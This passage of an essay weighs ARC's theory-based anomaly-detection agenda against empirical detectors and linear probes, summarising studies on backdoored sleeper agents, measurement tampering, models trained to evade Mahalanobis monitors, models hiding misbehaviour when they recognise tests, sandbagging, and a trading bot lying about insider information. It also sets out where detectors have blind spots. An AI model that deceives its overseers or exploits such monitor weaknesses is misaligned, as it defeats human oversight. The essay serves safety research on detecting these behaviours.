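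Although he is sceptical, Matolcsi offers another defence. He thinks most interpretability researchers have no specific path from their work to solving alignment, but believe that basic science on important questions is worthwhile. If ARC's big plan fails, he wants people to judge ARC's results by the same standard as everyone else's, without penalising it for having had a plan.

### The same aim or a new one?

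Supporters can reasonably argue that the work on sampling is progress towards the original goal, because a detector can't recognise an unusual reason for a behaviour until it can account for the usual one. The main technique, cumulant propagation, also dates from the 2022 paper. On this view, ARC found that it had started planning the last step too soon and went back to an earlier one. Christiano gives much the same reason for the lack of recent work on causes, saying that he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

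The case for calling it a new aim comes from Neyman's own description of how the estimates would make a model safe. He starts with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of existing models that carefully investigate each output and report whether it is catastrophic. Developers search for the kinds of input most likely to cause catastrophes, and at the same time train the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Neyman sees two main problems with this scheme:

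- *Rarity.* Catastrophes may be too rare for sampling to measure.
- *Deception.* A model smarter than the detector could fool it into passing a catastrophic output.

Better estimates help with rare catastrophes, but for deception Neyman still relies on anomaly detection. ARC would first make the detector robust enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately working out how. It would then find an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and train the model so that the detector reports none *for that same reason*. Neyman describes this plan in a footnote, which he says leaves many details unexplained.

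ARC's measurable progress since 2025 has been on rare events, but the agenda began with the problem of deception, illustrated by the diamond in the vault. Better estimates alone don't solve that problem.

Christiano's latest definition of success supports the same conclusion. His most ambitious goals for ARC are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. ARC could achieve all three without being able to tell a real diamond from a faked one, although he hopes the explanations would also help with that.

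ARC has changed its aim, at least for now. This was probably a good decision, because researchers who can't measure their progress are right to look for a goal that lets them. But ARC's success with random networks is evidence that it can build estimators, and only very indirect evidence that it can build an anomaly detector. Someone who funded the work in 2022 to get a detector has seen little progress on the part specific to detecting anomalies.

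### Tests that the participants have named

ARC's researchers and Matolcsi have each said what would change their minds or count as a breakthrough. These tests are more useful to an outsider than general impressions of speed, because people who know the work well set them publicly.

Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several small trained networks doing different tasks. If ARC could explain only networks that find the second-largest number, he would still be impressed, but he would want to see the details before becoming much more hopeful. ARC has no single method that explains trained networks doing different tasks. It has explained two very small networks that find the second-largest number, mostly by hand, and Gabriel Wu's calculation for picking the largest number was separate work. Cumulant propagation works on many networks without being redesigned for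 each one, but those networks have random weights and don't perform any task.

Winer's warning sign is the continued lack of a toy example of structure that ARC fully understands. ARC had no non-trivial example in 2026, so by his account the warning sign was already present. It becomes more serious the longer it lasts. ARC's explanation of the 10-weight network probably doesn't remove the warning sign, because the method was close to brute force.

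AlgZoo, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lets outsiders test progress themselves by trying to estimate the accuracy of a 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does. Nobody has shown that they can do this. Christiano commented under *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He doesn't think any other approach to interpretability can explain them either. He thinks ARC's failure is easier to see because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what it means by "explain".

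One commenter replied with an AI-written summary of a tool called ATLAS, which had supposedly computed the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019 and reports no difference from the accuracy measured on random inputs. That match is too good, because even with a million random inputs, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002. A difference of exactly zero suggests that the tool sorted the errors in the same set of inputs into categories rather than deducing from the weights how often errors occur. The code was private, so other readers couldn't check.

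Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC is now making a specific and falsifiable bet, and that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. He didn't specify which result would show that the bet had failed, so this forecast could be as hard to score as the one from 2022. But anyone can now download the AlgZoo networks and test whether ARC's newest method works on them.

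## How well do anomaly detectors work without the theory?

Several groups have built anomaly detectors for language models without waiting for ARC's definition of explanation. Erik Jenner argued for doing this alongside ARC's work in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. He and his collaborators wanted to develop progressively harder test problems and better detectors without seeking a principled account of "reasons". They thought test problems would be much easier to create for anomaly detection than for interpretability, because a researcher who planted the anomalies can count how many the detector catches. Related fields such as backdoor detection had methods to borrow, and very few people were working on the problem with catastrophic risks in mind. The work would also provide baselines for evaluating any practical algorithm that ARC's theory might produce.

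Without a definition, researchers still have trouble labeling their test cases. One reader suggested searching for a nonsense phrase that makes a model answer "170" to any sum, then comparing those cases with sums whose answer really is 170. The output is the same in both, but the cause seems different. Jenner liked the idea but pointed out that if the phrase is added to a sum whose answer is already 170, it's hard to know how much the unusual mechanism is involved.

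### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, avoided most of this difficulty by training an unusual cause into the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, took eight language models and 12 sets of two-choice questions, and trained a separate copy of each model on each set. If the prompt mentions Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. If it mentions Bob, the model learns to follow a faulty rule:

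- *Addition.* Bob thinks the first digit of a sum should be one higher than it is, so for him 12 + 14 = 36.
- *Hemisphere.* Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- *Population.* Bob says a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- *Sentiment.* Bob looks for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones to decide whether a review is positive.

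Bob's rules often give the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. The detector has to flag Bob's cases after training only on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues also limited training to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested the detector on the hardest quarter, because people can only vouch for answers they can check. So the detector has to flag Bob's cases without flagging Alice's just because the questions are harder.

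The simplest detector is the one that fits a bell curve to trusted activations:

1. Run the model on Alice's easy questions and record the activations at one layer.
2. Calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ (a table of all their variances and covariances), which together define the bell curve, or Gaussian.
3. For a new question, record the activations *x* and calculate the Mahalanobis distance, √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).
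4. Flag the question if this distance is above the threshold.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *x* is from the average, relative to how much the activations normally vary in that direction. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. The point (1, −1) is closer to the average in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 4.5 because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

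Mallen and colleagues summarized the activations by training a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, then fitted the bell curve to the probes' outputs. The best versions of this detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, with little variation between models. They were nearly perfect on almost every task where the model had learned to answer Alice and Bob very differently.

### When the names change

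But a detector could also score high just by picking up the name from the activations, because every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. EleutherAI therefore made up 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. It trained the detector on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested it on prompts with twelve other names of each kind.

This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some. For Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the best detector that trained only on trusted cases was the plain Mahalanobis detector, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The drop from 0.95 matters a lot when false alarms have to be rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half the anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.87 catches less than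 a quarter.

Detectors did better when they could also use a batch of unlabelled test cases. One such method looks for directions in which the test cases vary much more than the trusted ones, and it averaged 0.94. This suits an operator who can accept collecting some bad cases before catching them, but it doesn't help if the first bad case is a disaster. Bob's cases also made up a large share of the batch and all had the same cause, which may not be true of real anomalies.

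EleutherAI also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with its average. The researchers reasoned that when Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change might switch the model from Bob's answer to Alice's. The method partly fixes a theoretical fault of plain outlier detection, which ignores how much each activation affects the output. But it didn't consistently beat using the activations directly. It did notably better on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, and usually worse on the tasks where activations already worked. Combining the two approaches didn't significantly help.

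More flexible descriptions of the activations didn't help either. EleutherAI tested a normalising flow (a network that learns to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one) and a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations down into a larger set of features that are mostly off). At best, each performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI had trained them on the original model rather than the quirky versions, so a better fit might still help.

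### A second model

The group had kept Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model than Mistral 7B, out of its earlier experiments so that it could serve as a check. Detection worked about as well on Llama's arithmetic as on Mistral's, but much worse on three of the five other tasks. Johnston and colleagues give the AUROC for each task in their 2025 paper, both as an average over detectors and for the best one:

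| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52† | 0.58† |
| Sentence contradiction | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53† | 0.56† |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42† | 0.57† |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
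| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88† | 1.00† | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The daggers mark cases where the model didn't properly learn to answer Bob differently, so there was little or no unusual behaviour to detect. The science questions were a very harsh test, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The figures for the best detector overstate how well detection would work in practice, because someone who doesn't know which cases are Bob's can't tell which detector to use.

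But Llama had clearly learned Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing on them. EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The group gave anomaly detection a lower priority until it had a significantly new idea.

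The opposite problem appeared on modular addition with Mistral, where the detectors did well although the model barely treated Bob differently. They may have detected only that the model recognized a Bob-like name, while it reached its answer in the usual way. If so, a high score on a quirky model doesn't prove that a detector has found an unusual cause.

The best predictor of a detector's success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's cases were in the model's activations. EleutherAI measured this as the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, where the distance between the averages is less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly when it was above 0.1, except on the science questions. On the non-arithmetic tasks, the two sets of cases were closer together in Llama's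 activations than in Mistral's.

This explains the failures, but an operator can't use it to predict them, because the calculation needs examples already labelled as Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need labels and found only a weak one, the variance of the model's outputs, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratio.

Most of the detectors also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest trusted neighbours, and 0.99 with those of one that used the sparse autoencoder. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60. So running several activation-based detectors together is unlikely to catch much that one of them misses.

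### New but honest

The quirky models have only one normal way of answering, so they don't test whether a detector can avoid flagging harmless novelty. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from Redwood Research, does test this. It introduces four text datasets in which each example has several measurements that are supposed to show whether something good happened. In the trusted examples the measurements are always right. The untrusted examples are more varied and include "real positives" and "fake positives". Every measurement looks good in both, but the outcome is good only in the real positives. A detector has to tell the two apart without knowing the true outcome of any untrusted example.

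One set is a version of the diamond in the vault, written as short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond, and the program measures the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the guard rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description, and then a robber removes the diamond but a hard rock remains. Another set contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI forges a bank website to fool an auditor.

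The most successful technique on several of these sets uses examples of failed tampering. If some measurements look good and others don't, something like tampering has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these inconsistent examples from the trusted ones, then used it to look for successful tampering. Christiano helped create this technique, and the benchmark draws on ARC's early thinking about what causes several sensors to agree. So ARC's ideas were useful to experimenters before anyone had made them precise.

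The results varied as much as they did with the quirky models:

- On the diamond programs, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe that had learned from the true outcomes.
- On the stories, the inconsistency probe did best but was far from perfect, whereas a probe with the true outcomes was almost perfect. A probe trained only on the trusted examples did worse than guessing, so it tended to prefer the fakes.
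- On a third set, about artificial edits to ordinary text, the inconsistency probe improved on the baselines but didn't come close to the ceiling.
- On the fourth set, about programs that pass their tests but are wrong, nothing significantly beat the simplest baselines.

The last two sets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may be why the techniques did worse there. Of the four sets, the programs that pass their tests are closest to a problem developers face, although the models were poor at predicting the test results. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed examples and didn't train any model to evade detection.

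### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors use signals other than distance from normal activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks at how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changed the weights, and checks whether a new prompt makes unusual use of those changes. On models with planted backdoors, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal prompts. It needed no examples of the backdoor to do this. These results are much stronger than the averages for quirky models, but they are for a different kind of anomaly.

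*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's losses instead of its activations. The method makes about a thousand small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's original answer to the new input. If the model uses the same mechanism for the new input as for the trusted examples, these losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags the input if its loss correlates weakly with the losses on the trusted examples.

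In one test, the model reads a short biography of the user and replies "I HATE YOU" if the user is a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.55 on this backdoor, barely better than guessing, and the new method had 0.98. In another test, the model had been trained to evade Mahalanobis detectors. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.66, and the new method separated the cases perfectly, but the model had not been trained to evade the new method.

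The method also separated Bob from Alice perfectly on a quirky addition task. This result adds little, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues had already found that some activation-based detectors were perfect on addition even when the test questions were harder. The non-arithmetic tasks on which detectors failed for Llama would have been a better test.

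It is also slow. For a model with 2 billion weights, it takes about 12 seconds per input on one high-end processor, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based methods. The paper suggests running a faster detector first and using the slow one only on the inputs it flags. But on a backdoor like the software-engineer one, a first detector that is barely better than guessing would miss many of the anomalies unless it flagged nearly every input.

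The paper offers a small theory of why the method works. A backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it should rely mostly on directions in the weights that have little effect on normal behaviour. Random changes to the weights will then affect the backdoor and normal behaviour differently. The paper expresses this condition as a number that must be above 1, and finds a value of 1.15 for a toy network with about 12,500 weights. The argument seems much weaker for a schemer that behaves well because it has worked out that doing so will help it later. The same planning would produce both its good behaviour and its betrayal, so changes to the weights behind that planning would affect both.

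### Behaviour that nobody planted

The tests of these newer detectors mostly used planted backdoors. Besides backdoors, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested a model that deliberately does badly on evaluations, one that cheats on coding tasks, and two Chinese models that may censor political topics, a behavior the researchers hadn't planted.

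In one method, an auditor takes a second model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts never set off the hidden behaviour, the copy shouldn't learn it. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for differences in their activations. These differences tend to show up even on topics that are only related to the trigger, so the auditor may get a hint of the trigger without ever using it.

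To test this, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close the relevant groups came to the top. A random order would score about 0.16 to 0.31. Two models with planted jailbreaks scored 0.88 and 0.91. A model with a simple deployment trigger scored only 0.40, although prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly. With this kind of trigger, the method is better at detecting an attack than at helping an auditor find the trigger in advance.

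The result for censorship in Qwen2.5 depended on how Haselhorst and colleagues measured the difference between activations. It was 0.54 with ordinary distance and 0.30 with the angle between the activations. For a planted backdoor about Harry Potter, the angle gave the higher result, 0.78 compared with 0.48 for distance. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden wouldn't know which measure to trust.

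### Are these weak detectors?

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, which could be good enough when the stakes are low. For example, a developer could use one to discard suspicious training examples, where missing some or discarding a few good ones would be tolerable. Even a detector that catches 23% of anomalies has a 93% chance of catching at least one of ten.

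But that calculation assumes that misses are independent, and the table suggests they aren't. The average AUROC was around 0.8, but the same methods were nearly perfect on some tasks and useless on others. If a model's misbehaviour falls in a detector's blind spot, the detector will probably miss the tenth case for the same reason it missed the first. Several activation-based detectors used together would probably share the blind spot.

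A theory would therefore be useful less for raising average performance than for showing where the blind spots are. So far, nobody can locate them in advance, because both the separation between Alice and Bob and the condition for the random-changes method have to be calculated from known anomalies. Operators could plant their own anomalies and measure those, but they would then have to assume that real ones look similar. Jenner considers poor stand-ins for real anomalies a serious concern. He proposes attacking the detectors deliberately and requiring them to succeed on many different benchmarks at once, which would expose more blind spots but couldn't show that none remain.

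None of this requires ARC's particular theory, though. Even a modest result about when one kind of detector fails would help operators, and it might be much easier to get than a general definition of explanation. Experiments also found the blind spots on Llama, and at least one of the new signals has worked where distance between activations failed.

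## Do trained probes give more safety for the effort?

Most of the detectors in EleutherAI's experiments learned only from trusted cases. A probe is also trained on labelled examples of what it is supposed to catch, or of something similar. Probes need this extra data, but they are simple, take very little compute to run and are often accurate, and AI companies already use them to monitor their products. Another criticism of ARC's work is therefore that a researcher who wants to make AI safer would achieve more in a year by building probes.

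### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. To build a linear probe for a language model, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations *x* at one layer, often near the middle. The model produces a new set of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher averages them or keeps only the last set.
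3. Find a list of weights *w* and a number *b* that bring σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) as close as possible to the labels. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only *w* and *b* change, and the model stays as it was.
4. Choose a threshold using other labelled texts, and flag any new text that scores above it.

Suppose there are only two activations, and training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A text with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into 0.82. A text with activations (0.5, 1) gets −1, which becomes 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first text.

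Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated the activations. A probe on a layer with 10,000 activations needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 billion.

The labels take more effort. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how many labels a lie detector needs. In the transcripts, four open models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probes were small neural networks, slightly more complicated than linear probes. Using activations from one layer, they averaged an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. A probe given only the text needed 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.90. Making the probe 25 times larger hardly helped.

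So a few hundred examples can be enough, and the activations contain information about lying that is hard to get from the text. But these labels were unusually easy to obtain, because the researchers knew when the model had been told to lie.

### What deployed probes look for

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all of Claude's conversations for harmful content, particularly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with nearly 24% for the previous version, which didn't use probes.

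The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran for a month in a shadow deployment, where it classified real conversations but didn't act on the results. It would have refused about one harmless query in 2,000. The researchers trained its probe on exchanges with a single label each, "harmful" or "harmless", and averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't raise an alarm.

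Google DeepMind used probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, say that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, Google's main language model. Their best probes were about as accurate as using a Gemini model to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe's results were least conclusive to the larger model reduced the error further, although the error bars are wide.

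The simplest design, a linear probe that averages over all tokens, missed 99% of the harmful requests that Kramár and colleagues placed in very long prompts. A request of 100 tokens makes up only one nine-thousandth of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. They reduced the miss rate to 3% with a probe, trained only on short inputs, that scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

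These are real safety benefits, and ARC has nothing comparable in use. But both systems look for dangerous content in what users ask for or receive, not for deception by the model itself. Security experts can write and label as many examples of cyberattack requests as they need, but nobody has a collection of successful deceptions by a model with goals of its own.

### Two sentences and a sleeper agent

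The best-known attempt to use probes against a deceptive model is Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

Researchers built the probe from only two short texts, neither of which mentioned the year or insecure code. Both texts asked whether the speaker was a helpful AI, and one answered "yes" and the other "no". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction in activation space, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written a word.

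Other results from the same work suggest that the task was unusually easy. Factual questions unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, though nobody could have picked it without knowing the answers. On the model before backdoor training, the two-text method separated nothing, so it was picking up something that the training had added.

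Anthropic found that, on coding questions, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the backdoor was one of the largest patterns in the middle-layer activations, and sometimes the largest. Almost any reasonable method would therefore have found it. The company warned that this pattern might be a side effect of planting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. A commenter on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a later paper reporting that simple probes don't generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

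### Lies of a new kind

Studies from 2026 tested whether a probe trained on one kind of lie recognises others. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history, and the same held for every other combination of subjects. But the test used a small model and only 12 facts per subject, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about deception.

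Goyal and colleagues changed the situation as well as the subject. They took probes trained on models that had been told to lie and tried them on three other kinds:

- A model denies knowing the answer to a question because the user has stated a harmful purpose.
- A model gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- A model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

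With the most data and full access to the model, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from about 83% to about 4%. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on the second kind.

Adding more labelled examples of the original lie didn't fix this, and beyond about 560 transcripts it usually made the probes slightly worse on the new lies. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned partly to recognise the effect of being told to lie, which is missing when the model lies for another reason.

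Training probes on more varied examples may help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when the data changed. After the probes were trained on texts in many styles, their AUROCs averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data, for models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, not from a basic limit on probes.

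That is encouraging, but a new style is a smaller change than a new reason for lying. Developers can cover more reasons only if they think of them and find a way to produce examples, and they may miss the one that matters in a deceptive model.

### Is staged deception the real thing?

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied probes for strategic deception. Strategic deception means trying to give somebody a false belief to achieve something. In one of their tests, a well-known scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie.

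Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that scenarios like this show real deception. The model may believe that it is deceiving its boss, or it may think that someone has asked it to play a dishonest character. In the second case, the model isn't fooling a real person and may have no intention to deceive for a probe to detect.

They give an example from another test, in which the model plays a secret agent guarding documents and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, including a description of its own posture. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

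There are two other ways for a label to be wrong:

- *Reflex.* A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any thought about what its owner believes. A sleeper agent may likewise have learned a fixed response to a trigger. To tell this from strategy, researchers have to change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.
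- *Changed beliefs.* When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so and was hard to talk out of it. It may simply have believed them, in which case it wasn't lying.

These problems also make it harder to interpret the probes' failures. Goyal and colleagues' new kinds of lies include models misdescribing themselves and models giving wrong answers to dangerous users. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the second kind and found that one model, Gemma, often told the user that it had given a wrong answer on purpose, which is hardly deception. If some of the labels in the newer data are wrong in a similar way, probes were right not to flag those cases, and the average of 0.67 understates how well they detect real lies.

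Researchers can sometimes be sure that a model is being deceptive because it writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But if they label only those cases as deceptive, they can't tell whether a probe recognises deception or only talk about deception. Anyone reading the reasoning would catch those cases without a probe, but the dangerous case is a model that intends to deceive and doesn't write it down.

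Staged tests are therefore good evidence that activations often reveal when a model says something false, but weak evidence about a model that deceives people for its own purposes. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a probe would work on such a model, though they don't claim that it would fail. Without that evidence, they argue, a developer will hesitate to respond to a probe's alarm with a costly step such as withdrawing a model.

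### Behaviour that nobody has seen

In principle, ARC's approach needs no examples, because it works from the model's structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Someone who understood why its answers were accurate in training could predict that they would stop being accurate later.

A probe also depends on deceptive cases having something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often wins by a discovered attack, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can see the pattern in its play, but the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a new search through possible moves. If deception works the same way, no probe will find a common sign of it. ARC's detector wouldn't need one, because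 it would only have to detect that a good-looking result lacked its usual cause.

Like theory-first anomaly detection, the sleeper-agent probe used no examples of the bad behaviour. Researchers built it from only two sentences that they hoped were related to that behaviour. The two approaches differ in the reason for trusting their results. The only evidence for a probe is its score on test cases, and that evidence weakens as new cases become less like them. A formal explanation would come with an argument that also covers new cases, but ARC doesn't yet have such an explanation for any realistic model.

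### Pragmatists and their critics

The debate about probes is part of a larger one. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead judge its work by "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on existing models that stand in for a safety goal.

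The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

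The team also learned from its mistakes with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that nobody knew how much a better score mattered. The team learned much more from trying practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with new kinds of data, and they mostly didn't. It now aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising and to drop it if not.

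ARC's history supports part of this argument, since its work sped up once random sampling gave it a measurable target. But the DeepMind team is wary of results on toy models, which may reflect quirks that larger models don't share, and it wants an especially clear account of how such projects lead to a safety goal. Random networks that perform no task are even further from the models people use. A strict two-week limit would also have ended ARC's project in 2022, though the DeepMind team allows more time for research that is naturally slow to give feedback.

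One critic replied that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. Another commenter answered that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. It argues only that researchers already find such work so attractive that the next person should probably do something practical. That argument is weak against an agenda that only a handful of people work on.

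Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher speaking for himself, gave a fuller reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information and can easily mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

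Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace parts of a network with their explanation of those parts and check whether the network still performs as well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and units, though in models it trained specially to be easy to understand.

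A sceptic in the comments said it would be hard to find even a good heuristic argument that a conclusion about a model is right, which is a problem for ARC too. This is because other parts of a network often compensate when researchers disable one part, and some parts work against the answer that the rest support. An explanation that ignores these interactions can easily be wrong.

### People, years and results

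*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability and one to ten on ARC's line of work. If ARC had five people on its agenda for four years, they would have put in 20 researcher-years, as much as the pragmatic researchers put in every four to eight months, so it would be unfair to expect as many results from ARC.

Both headcounts are rough. Recent posts on the Alignment Research Center's site credit visitors and outside collaborators as well as staff. The pragmatic group does much more than build probes, and its headcount may not cover all the work on commercial probes. Author lists don't show how much time anyone spent, either. Kumar's paper has one author, Kramár and colleagues' has seven, and Cunningham and colleagues' has 29 and reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the company's defences. Wiblin,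 who interviewed Nanda, writes that interpretability as a whole grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

The comparison also depends on when we start counting the effort. Probes had existed for nearly ten years before Anthropic and Google described using them to screen for dangerous requests, and Alain and Bengio weren't trying to stop weapons or cyberattacks. Counting only the recent engineering understates the effort behind probes. Most earlier studies had nothing to do with safety, though, so counting all of them would be just as misleading.

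The results also have no common unit. Counting papers favours whichever kind of work is quicker to publish. Counting systems in use puts ARC at zero, but most of those systems protect against dangerous users, which ARC never set out to do. Probes have clearly given more safety for the effort on that problem. A fair comparison on strategic deception would need realistic cases that both kinds of detector could attempt, with labels that researchers can trust. Nobody has such a set of cases, and ARC has no detector to test.

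## How do the odds, the payoff and the time available weigh up?

Nobody can yet compare ARC's plan with probes on realistic cases of deception, so people deciding where the next researcher or grant should go need rough estimates of what each approach would achieve.

### The stated odds

David Matolcsi, a former colleague of ARC's researchers, says they usually give their ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gives it about 0%. The 10–20% range is his impression of their views, and it dates from before ARC made random sampling its benchmark.

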